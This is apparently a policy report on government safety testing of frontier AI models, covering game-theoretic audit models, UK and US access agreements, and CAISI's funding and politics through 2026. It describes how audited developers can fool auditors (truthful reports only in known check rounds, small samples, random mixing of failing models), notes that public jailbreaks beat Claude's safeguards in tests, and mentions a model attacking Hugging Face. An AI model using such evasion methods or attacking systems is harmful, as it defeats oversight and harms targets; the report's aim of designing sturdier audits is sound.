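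An auditor in their game can spend 1 on good tests, which catch an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, or spend nothing and catch nobody. Developers race each other to market. Skipping safety work makes a developer faster but risks a disaster, and an auditor who catches it slows it down. Developers see how good their auditor is before they decide. The important case is the one in which good tests are enough to frighten them into working safely, while under a poor auditor they cut corners. With a government payment of 1.2 per developer, the auditor earns:

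| The auditor's choice | Paid only for catching a violation | Paid unless it misses a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in good tests | −1 | 0.2 |
| Invests nothing | 0 | 0 |

When auditors are paid for catching violations, one with good tests loses its investment, because the tests deter the violations it would be paid to catch. Auditors therefore learn not to invest in good tests, and developers learn that they can be unsafe. When auditors are paid by default, a good one keeps its payment of 1.2, but a careless one loses it because its clients cut corners and it misses the violations. The payment has to be larger than the extra cost of good tests, which is 1 in this model.

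Even this scheme does not make every auditor careful. If developers are unsafe whatever the auditor does, an auditor with good tests has only a 36 per cent chance of catching both competitors and keeping its fee, and it loses about 0.57 on average. A market that starts badly can therefore take a long time to recover. Bova and colleagues also warn that when the risk is low, very strict auditors can delay work that society would prefer to see finished sooner.

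The scheme works only if the government eventually discovers the violations that auditors missed. With frontier AI, a dangerous capability that auditors missed might be discovered only when somebody uses it, so the government would need re-checks like those in Gujarat. Without them, a careless auditor could keep its fee for years.

### Adding journalists and chatbots

Users in these games know how good their regulators are, but the games don't include a way for them to find out. To supply this knowledge, *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators as a fourth group, which advises users on whether to adopt an AI system. A commentator can either investigate, which lowers its payoff but gives the right answer, or guess. Its reputation then rises or falls depending on whether its advice was correct.

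If a commentator's guesses are wrong half the time, and its reputation rises by 1 for right advice and falls by 1 for wrong advice, investigating gains it 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average. The researchers' values for the cost of investigating include 0.5 and 5. The commentator will investigate at 0.5 but not at 5, so expensive journalism needs a much larger reward for being right.

The result also depends on whom the commentators investigate. When they report accurately on developers, users adopt only safe systems and developers make them, so the regulators can stay idle. When they report on regulators, all four groups can settle into behaving well if the regulator's funding covers the cost of enforcement and the fine is larger than the cost of safety. Of these games, this one comes closest to Ayres and Braithwaite's third party.

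The idle-regulator result deserves little weight for frontier AI. It assumes that a journalist who spends enough will learn whether a system is safe, but even governments struggle to do so without the developer's help. A journalist has a better chance of learning whether a regulator did its job, but only if the regulator publishes something about its work.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) kept the payoffs of Alalawi and colleagues but replaced the players with chatbots, using OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. In single-round games, letting users judge regulators by reputation made the GPT-4o players more trusting and more compliant, even when the cost of enforcement was set at 5. It had the opposite effect on the Mistral players, moving users towards adopting nothing and both developers and regulators towards cutting corners.

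The ten-round games were inconclusive. Developers and regulators played by GPT-4o began cooperatively and became less so, while cooperation among the Mistral players dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data influenced their choices, but leave that for others to test. The two models' results were more similar when the researchers gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator. In those games, the most common outcome was that users adopted nothing and developers and regulators cut corners. But whether a regulator's reputation helped or hurt in the basic single-round game depended on the model, so the experiment is better evidence about these two models, which are now old, than about officials or companies.

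*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models users who choose between two kinds of AI agent. One seeks the user's approval, and the other audits each request for harm before acting, which makes it less convenient. Users weigh their own satisfaction against harm to their community. If the share of users who choose the auditing agent passes a certain threshold, that agent almost always takes over; below the threshold, users drift back to the approval-seeking agent. The game assumes that people can tell afterwards when an agent has let them down and that they talk to each other about it. Once the auditing agent dominates, it stays dominant even if its audit measures the wrong harms. Companies and governments do not adopt audits in quite this way, but an early audit standard could well become entrenched for similar reasons, so it would be worth getting the standard right before everyone relies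 on it.

### Developers that learn the audit

A developer audited every few months learns how the auditor works. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure in each of twelve rounds to an auditor who checks only some of the figures. They tested five ways of gaming the reports against five audit policies. They gave the players no payoffs, so the simulation shows how each policy performs against each way of gaming but has no stable outcome to find.

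The company's simplest trick, if it knows which rounds the auditor will check, is to report the truth in those and exaggerate in the rest, so the auditor sees no discrepancy. One of the five policies was to check every round after a suspicious one, but it was never triggered because the company never looked suspicious. Choosing the rounds to check at random and keeping them secret defeats the trick.

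A developer can also hide an exaggeration by supplying less evidence. Suppose it reports that its model refuses 35 per cent of a class of dangerous requests when the true figure is 30 per cent. If the report rests on 1,000 cases, the auditor's margin for chance error is about 3 percentage points, so the 5-point gap stands out. With 100 cases, the margin grows to about 9 points and the same exaggeration passes. Secret dates would not help here, but the auditor can insist on a minimum number of cases. Query limits and sample sizes determine how large a lie the auditor can notice, though they can look like minor technical matters in negotiations over access.

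Secrecy also has a drawback, according to *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's game, people have asked an AI company to delete their data, and the company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data's influence from its model. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, while less thorough removal risks a fine. The auditor chooses how many tests to run and pays for them. Both sides do better when the auditor commits to a level of testing and announces it first, because the company can then adjust to it. The game assumes that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, though a real regulator would probably know less. The paper's experiments on real data tested deletion methods, not how companies respond to auditors.

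The two results are compatible. In Lin and colleagues' model, the auditor discloses how much it will test, while in Burnat and Davidson's, the company exploits knowing when it will be tested. An auditor can announce that it will check four of the next twelve reports without saying which four.

A developer can also pass an audit by mixing models. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator with black-box access that wants to keep out every developer that breaks its rules without losing any that comply. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences under which a developer's earnings depend on its test results. It succeeds if compliant developers can expect to earn back the fee and the others cannot, because the others then choose to stay out. This assumes that developers know how good their own systems are and decide based on expected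 profit.

Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme exists only if every random mixture of failing models also fails and a technical condition about borderline cases holds. Ordinary checklists often violate the first condition. Suppose a model must score at least 60 per cent on each of two safety tests. One model scores 90 on the first and 40 on the second, and another scores 40 and 90, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of them at random scores about 65 on both tests and passes, even though every answer comes from a failing model.

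The regulator could fail all such mixtures, but it would also turn away some honest developers whose single model scores 65 on both tests, because a mixture and a single model with those scores look the same from outside. More testing of the same kind would not tell them apart, but a record of which model answered each request would, and only the developer can provide it.

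## 2023 and 2024: the first voluntary testing agreements in Britain and the United States

When Britain began asking for access to frontier models in 2023, no law required developers to agree. Later that year, the United States ordered developers to share safety test results but did not make them hand over models for testing. Both governments were in the weak position of the tester in the games above, who can punish a refusal only with some bad press.

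### A taskforce changes its purpose

The British body that won the first promises of access began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, and testing was not its original job. (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system on which others can build products.) The UK government set aside £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023. According to its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for AI infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, so that Britain would have "sovereign" capabilities. Safety mattered largely because people would not adopt a technology they distrusted.

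Perrigo recounted in *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025) that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street in May. On 12 June Sunak announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. He now described the £100 million as money for AI safety. Six days later the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce and made safety research a key focus of its work.

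"Early" access might mean access before a model's public release, but "priority" access could mean being served ahead of other customers once a model is on sale. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

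In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China attended and signed a general declaration about AI risks, but Britain did not invite it to the session on testing. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, gave MPs two reasons on 8 November, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said that Western AI companies did not serve customers in China and Chinese ones did not serve customers abroad. He also thought that such intrusive testing called for countries that already cooperated on security.

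Clifford told the MPs that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. The chair's statement from the session, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that testing should happen both before and after deployment. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders do some of the testing. No company committed to handing over any particular model. The statement doesn't specify how long before release testers would get access, how much access they would have, or what would happen if a company refused.

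In the statement, governments accepted a role in testing models "developed within their countries", without giving up their responsibility to protect citizens from models deployed there. The quoted phrase was especially awkward for Britain because eight of the nine companies were American and the other, Mistral, was French. Google's DeepMind did its research in London, so Britain had a decent claim to test its models, but the statement gave it a weaker claim to test OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

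Officials and politicians soon described the outcome in firmer terms than the statement itself. In its summary on the *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) page, the UK government said the parties had agreed to collaborate on testing. Greg Clark, who chaired the MPs' committee, went further in UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*, describing an agreement that developers would submit new models to Britain's institute. By Clark's account, a company that released a model without submitting it to the institute first had broken its word, though it had not breached the statement as written.

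Britain created the AI Safety Institute out of the taskforce and launched it at the summit. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The two institutes agreed to work together from the start, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

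### The contracts behind the promises

In practice, access depended on contracts with each company. Five months after Sunak's announcement, Britain was still negotiating them with the first three developers. Clifford told the committee that the contracts were hugely complex because they had to deal with trade secrets, intellectual property and security. He acknowledged that the promises were not binding and that the companies could, in theory, withdraw the next day.

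He also said Britain wanted its government testers to get each model in whatever form the public would get it. For a chatbot, testing through the chat window was the minimum. If customers could fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data, the testers should be able to as well. If the company meant to publish the weights, the testers needed the whole model. Britain was not asking the three companies for weights, because they were not releasing them to the public.

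Companies could easily accept this principle because it exposed little that customers would not soon see. It suits tests of what ordinary users can do with a model, but not searches for abilities that the model's refusals conceal. To find those abilities, Britain would have needed a version with reduced safeguards, which would have been harder to get from companies that could leave at any time.

Britain also had secrets to protect, since a well-informed question about a biological weapon can reveal which steps a government considers difficult. The access agreements therefore included what Clifford called logging-free access, under which the companies would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of a model.

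### What each side brought

The British government gave its institute more money than most testers ever have. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the committee that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. Developers did not have to pay for the tests.

Finding people was harder. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, repeated a saying that everyone who truly understood frontier AI would fit into one train carriage. Anyone good enough to test the models was likely to have worked for the companies or invested in them. Hogarth had invested in them. Sarah Munby, Donelan's most senior official, said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 13 December that she had gone through his investments line by line. He took no salary and agreed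 to sell every holding related to the taskforce's work, at its value on the day of his appointment, so he could not profit from what he learned. But the department would not promise to publish the details. The MP Rebecca Long Bailey said the public would have to trust the department, and Munby replied that government usually worked that way.

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* states that by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco, near several of the developers. The institute had also published Inspect, its software for running tests, which companies could use for free.

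Britain also brought classified knowledge. Clifford argued that the companies did not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the institute's advisory board.

In return, the companies provided the models and their engineers' time, and risked delaying their releases. Clifford recalled that OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 after finishing it in the summer of 2022, when it had no serious competitor. He expected far more pressure to release the next model quickly, since customers cannot use a model while it is being tested.

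### The dispute over delivery

In December 2023, Donelan told the committee that the institute had tested some older models but not the next generation, because those models were not ready. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The Bletchley statement covers neither point. The newspaper also reported that the institute had access to Gemini Ultra, a Google model that was not yet public.

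That spring, press reports said that several other companies had not given Britain any access to their models before release. The institute's first published results, in May, did not show whether this was true, because they came from April tests of models that were already public. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. The institute identified the models only by colours, so readers could not tell which companies' models had done badly.

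On 28 May the MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). Accounts of the report differ on how sure the MPs were that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing. Rowe's *MPs on AI* states this as fact, and adds that the MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, in breach of the Bletchley agreement. LBC's *AI regulators in UK are 'under-resourced', warns science committee chairman* says the MPs were concerned by "suggestions" that this had happened. LBC's version is safer, because the committee did not name a refusal that it had confirmed itself.

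It was unclear who had promised what. Sunak had named three companies and Clifford nine. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, listed four in *Safety first?*: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. If that list was right, Meta had broken no promise, because it had never promised pre-release access. The MPs' proposal to name companies was still sensible, because bad press can deter a refusal only if the public knows who refused.

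Secrecy also made the dispute hard to resolve. In May 2024 a minister, Viscount Camrose, told Parliament that the institute would publish findings where appropriate, after considering commercial secrets and national security (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Those concerns are good reasons to withhold a test result, but less convincing reasons to withhold the date on which a company provided a model.

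### The Seoul commitments

South Korea and Britain hosted a second summit in May 2024, which could have made the Bletchley promises more precise. Sixteen companies, including one from China, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. They promised to publish frameworks setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

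The companies' commitments were more specific than Bletchley about their own conduct but added almost nothing on government access. The companies agreed to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", including tests by their home governments, which for an American company meant the US government. They also agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by saying that no government took part.

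### The American agreements

The US institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each would give it "access to major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also research testing methods with the companies and suggest safety improvements. It would work closely with its British counterpart on those suggestions, which gave Britain a second way to take part in testing American models.

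These promises were clearer than the earlier ones because each was between one company and one government and plainly covered the period before release. But the announcement does not define a major model or specify how many days the testers would get. Both agreements were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute's successor later renegotiated them.

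| Promise | Which models | When | How deep | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Britain, June 2023 | Unspecified | "Early or priority" | Unspecified | Nothing specified |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | The next generation | Before and after deployment | Unspecified | Nothing specified |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier models | No government access promised | No government access promised | Not applicable |
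| To the United States, August 2024 | "Major new models" | Before and after release | Unspecified in the announcement | Not legally binding |

### The first joint tests

The two institutes published their first joint pre-deployment results in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model they had tested, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their report on OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, followed in December, about two weeks after that model's release. They tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and they also tested Claude's safeguards. In some tests, the model answered sets of questions. In others, it worked through a task with software tools, and the testers compared it with earlier models on the same task.

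The US institute gave each model 40 public hacking challenges. Claude solved 13 (32.5 per cent) and o1 solved 18 (45 per cent), while the best earlier model had solved 14 (35 per cent). If the 40 are treated as a random sample of such challenges, each score has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, so the tests could have revealed a large jump in ability but not a small one.

The result on safeguards was clearer. The testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked on the version of Claude they were given. Other models of the time had the same weakness. The finding was useful to Anthropic, but anyone with an ordinary account could have discovered something similar after the release.

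Both institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. Testers under those limits may underestimate a model, because more work on prompts and tools often brings out abilities that a first attempt misses. Britain had not named the models it tested in April. The joint tests showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model together and publish results that named it, although neither institute could have stopped the release.

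### Was voluntary access the right choice?

The main argument for voluntary testing was speed. Donelan told the committee in December 2023 that the next models would arrive within six months, while passing a law in Britain took about a year on average. She said officials in Brussels expected their AI Office to take two to three years to become fully functional. Britain could start testing immediately if the companies agreed.

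She also argued that a government should understand the risks before writing rules about them. Mian similarly pointed out that the tests were so new that officials still had much to learn about doing them well. A law passed in 2023 might have required tests that soon became useless. Working with the companies gave officials practice, and a company is probably more open with engineers who are trying to learn than with inspectors who may fine it.

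The argument about learning is stronger than the one about speed. The first joint results appeared a year after the Bletchley summit, and by Donelan's own estimate a bill introduced at the summit could have become law by then, though an election in July 2024 would have made that difficult. But the government could have tested models under voluntary agreements while preparing a law that gave it a right of access. It could also have limited the law to a duty to provide models and a minimum period for testing, and left the choice of tests to the institute.

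Critics objected that the companies could stop cooperating whenever it suited them. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that most governments had chosen not to pass binding rules and several had set up institutes instead. The companies may have valued the absence of binding rules more than free testing. There is no evidence that Britain traded a delay in legislation for access, but Donelan defended the delay partly by pointing to the access she had secured.

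In the United States, the prospect of a law may have helped persuade companies to accept testing. The August agreements came during a push for AI regulation that included a controversial California bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). A company that faces a bill has a reason to show that voluntary testing works. However, California's governor vetoed that bill in September, and the joint report on o1 still appeared in December, so the threat of that law cannot have been the only reason OpenAI continued to cooperate.

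Clark raised a different worry with Donelan, that large companies might welcome rules that kept smaller rivals out. Clifford had already rejected the charge of regulatory capture because the testing applied to a few very large companies and not to small ones. That answers the worry about smaller rivals, but a tester could still go easy on a company to avoid losing access, and neither government had arranged for anyone outside to check.

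Britain started slowly but got access later. In April 2026 its institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By then the institute had years of practice and a reputation that made its findings useful to the company, but it still had no legal right to access future models.

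## The United States from 2025 to November 2026: more access, little money and no public reports

The Trump administration inherited the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, and by May 2026 three more developers had agreed to let it test their models before release. CAISI's yearly budget did not grow with the work, and in June the administration told it to stop publishing its results.

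The new name dropped "safety", and CAISI's work moved towards national security. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to lead national-security assessments of AI models, according to the Bloomberg report *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). The plan also encouraged regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing laws to AI. CAISI cannot punish a developer, but its findings could in principle reach an agency that can, so handing over a model becomes slightly riskier for the developer.

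### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was good at finding weak points in cybersecurity defences. Most large programs contain flaws that nobody has reported. Few people have the skill to find them, so a model that can do so lets many more people repair these flaws, or use them to break in before they are repaired.

This gave the government a more urgent reason to want early access. When the institute measured hacking ability on 40 practice challenges in late 2024, the scores were useful mostly as a hint of what later models might do. A model that finds real flaws is useful immediately. Officials can search their own systems and warn banks and power companies before a criminal or a foreign government has a similar tool, and earlier access leaves more time for repairs.

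More powerful people in Washington now took an interest. According to Claims Journal, they included Susie Wiles, who is Trump's chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, who directs national cyber policy. Bessent's involvement makes sense because banks are obvious targets. Senators drafting the Treasury's budget later warned that AI models could exploit unreported flaws at financial institutions, as MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reported. In May Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos, one of the first for Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

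The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to let more customers use Mythos. Relations with the company were already bad. The Pentagon was in court over whether it could declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump had said the government would phase out the company's tools over six months. So the government was trying to stop using Anthropic's products while it badly needed to examine the newest one.

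### The agreements of 5 May 2026

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, which could spare companies from negotiating with several agencies separately.

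CAISI got deeper access than any described in the announcements of 2023 and 2024. Developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it's unclear whether the agreements require them to do so every time.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, meaning computers and buildings approved for secret material. This should protect the testers' questions better than the access without logging that Britain negotiated in 2023, because the questions do not have to pass through the developer's ordinary systems.

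People from other parts of the government may join the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. This lets a small centre borrow specialists it could not afford to employ. But a developer that signs an agreement with a civilian office can then have its models examined by people from agencies with very different aims. In principle, staff of the Pentagon, which is Anthropic's opponent in court, could help examine Anthropic's models.

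CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is far more than the two joint reports of 2024 would suggest. But the total appears to include assessments made after release, and a two-day check counts the same as a two-month study. NIST did not say how many days CAISI gets with a model, whether it can see internal activations, or who decides what it may publish.

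### What ten million dollars buys

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The FDA collects more than that in fees for three full drug applications. CAISI also has a $10 million loan spread over two years, so it had about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

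The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help civilian agencies replace old computer systems. Since May 2025 the fund has given priority to projects that will repay the full amount, though according to MeriTalk it may accept partial repayment for urgent cybersecurity needs. If CAISI must repay it all, it will owe the equivalent of a full year's appropriation. A loan can pay for computers now, but it is a poor way to fund long-term staff.

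Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The two comparisons mostly agree once the loan is taken into account, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million.

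If a technical employee costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, and CAISI spends a fifth of its money on computing, $10 million pays for about 27 people. That is about five for each developer with an agreement, and the same people also have to assess foreign models and work on standards. With $100 million, CAISI could employ about 267.

More money alone would not solve the hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested "tours of duty", in which experts work for the government for a limited time. Such stints are probably the only realistic way to get people who have recently built frontier models. They also mean many testers will have come from the companies they test, and may hope to go back.

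### The bills in Congress

No law establishes CAISI, so an administration can rename, move or close it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to establish it in law and give it more money. By the start of December 2026, the funding stood as follows.

| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | In place |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million over two years | In place |
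| H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill on CAISI | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Through committee in June, no floor vote reported |
| The wider AI package | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | Supporters hoping for a vote before 3 January |

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient". He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both.

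He said nobody could yet know how much money CAISI would need. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, gives another reason: House rules bar such a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending, and the ceiling was $20 million. Both reasons may be true. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum, so party disagreement was not the obstacle at that stage.

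The bill then stalled. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a model had attacked the company Hugging Face, and Obernolte told the hearing that week that this showed how urgent CAISI's work was. Two months later, none of the Science Committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine the bills into one for a vote in December.

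He still hoped to pass the wider package before the new Congress met on 3 January, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the package with Obernolte, was reworking its safety provisions and might proceed without him.

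The package that would give CAISI $100 million would also, for three years, override state laws on how developers build their models. Most Democrats thought the draft of that provision too broad. A federal tester with that much money would be a real gain, but the states would lose some of their power to regulate. H.R. 9363 on its own would provide less money and avoid the dispute over state laws.

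Even if Congress passed one of these bills, it would only authorise the spending, and a separate appropriation would have to provide the money. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, but the Senate's version of the relevant spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. The House version proposed a 31 per cent cut to a group of science agencies that includes NIST, CAISI's parent. That figure is not for CAISI itself, and Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) predicted that the two chambers would end up closer together, but the proposed cut still makes a sudden tenfold increase hard to imagine.

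### Two directors and a missing notice

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, but the White House made him leave after four days. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Disclosure and a rule against handling his former employer's cases would have dealt with much of the fair objection to putting a developer's recent employee in charge of testing its models and its rivals' models. Disqualifying candidates because they once worked at an unpopular company would remove a large part of CAISI's already small pool.

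Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned after a few months. By November CAISI had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing both jobs.

CAISI also took down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for a time. White House officials told it to do so while they finished an executive order, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. The removal did not end the agreements, which the press had already reported, but it made the companies' promises harder for the public to check.

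### The order of June 2026

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that agencies may not turn the scheme into a compulsory licence or permit. If the 30 days are calendar days, they include about 21 working days, close to the 20 in Europe's code of practice. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer only two days and still be within the limit.

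The order also changed who had influence over testing. Cairncross and Bessent had wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, and the Journal's sources called the order a win for them. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

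Cairncross and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models and sharing the results within the government. In August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November CAISI was still not publishing, although the halt had looked temporary.

The White House gave little public explanation. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that many agencies were carrying out the president's AI agenda together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. There are plausible security reasons not to publish, however. A report that ranks models by hacking ability would help a foreign spy service choose which one to steal. A list of failed attacks would reveal what the government can detect, and a description of a successful one may help somebody repeat it.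 Results from classified tests may be impossible to publish without revealing the secret knowledge behind the questions.

These reasons for withholding details apply much less to a summary, and developers already publish summaries of government findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. Readers can't tell whether CAISI found nothing or found serious problems that the government kept secret. Leaving the decision to security agencies alone also creates a conflict of interest. Spies use unreported software flaws too, so an agency may prefer silence for reasons unrelated to public safety.

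OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers and called for it to have more money and responsibility. CAISI cannot block a release, its staff understand the models, and OpenAI may have preferred an examiner it already knew. Analysts told the Journal that companies might worry that security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment.

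Before the halt, a CAISI report could embarrass a company or give it an independent result to show customers. Without public reports, developers risk less by granting access, but they also gain less. CAISI has also lost the only penalty it could impose by itself, which was bad press.

### The export restrictions on Anthropic's models

The administration did restrict some models in 2026, but CAISI played only a small part in the decision. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. These controls limit what companies may supply to foreigners. Transformer describes a struggle for influence over the decision among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

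Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. He also held technical meetings with Anthropic. But Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to work with the company on reopening access. CAISI also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Transformer was arguing for a stronger CAISI and relied partly on unnamed sources, so it may overstate the neglect, but the memo that left CAISI out supports its account.

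The threat of export controls could have made voluntary testing much more stable, because losing foreign customers hurts a developer far more than bad press. But the threat encourages developers to cooperate only if cooperating helps them avoid the controls. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI, which apparently tested its model, but the company still faced restrictions. A developer confident in its model would have had a strong reason to let CAISI examine it thoroughly if the restrictions had depended on test results. When they depend on political allies instead, spending money on lobbying is likely to help a developer more than lending engineers to the testers.

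Some members of Congress want a mandatory review instead. On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models and information about their training before release. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30, and a developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

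This is stricter for the examiner than the FDA's deadlines, since a drug does not reach the market just because the agency is late. With too few reviewers, a mandatory review could become a 60-day wait followed by automatic permission. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is right about clearances, but the government may also lack capacity.

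### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had begun calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on it. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. NIST's old web page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

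CAISSI's new reporting line matters more than its name. Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

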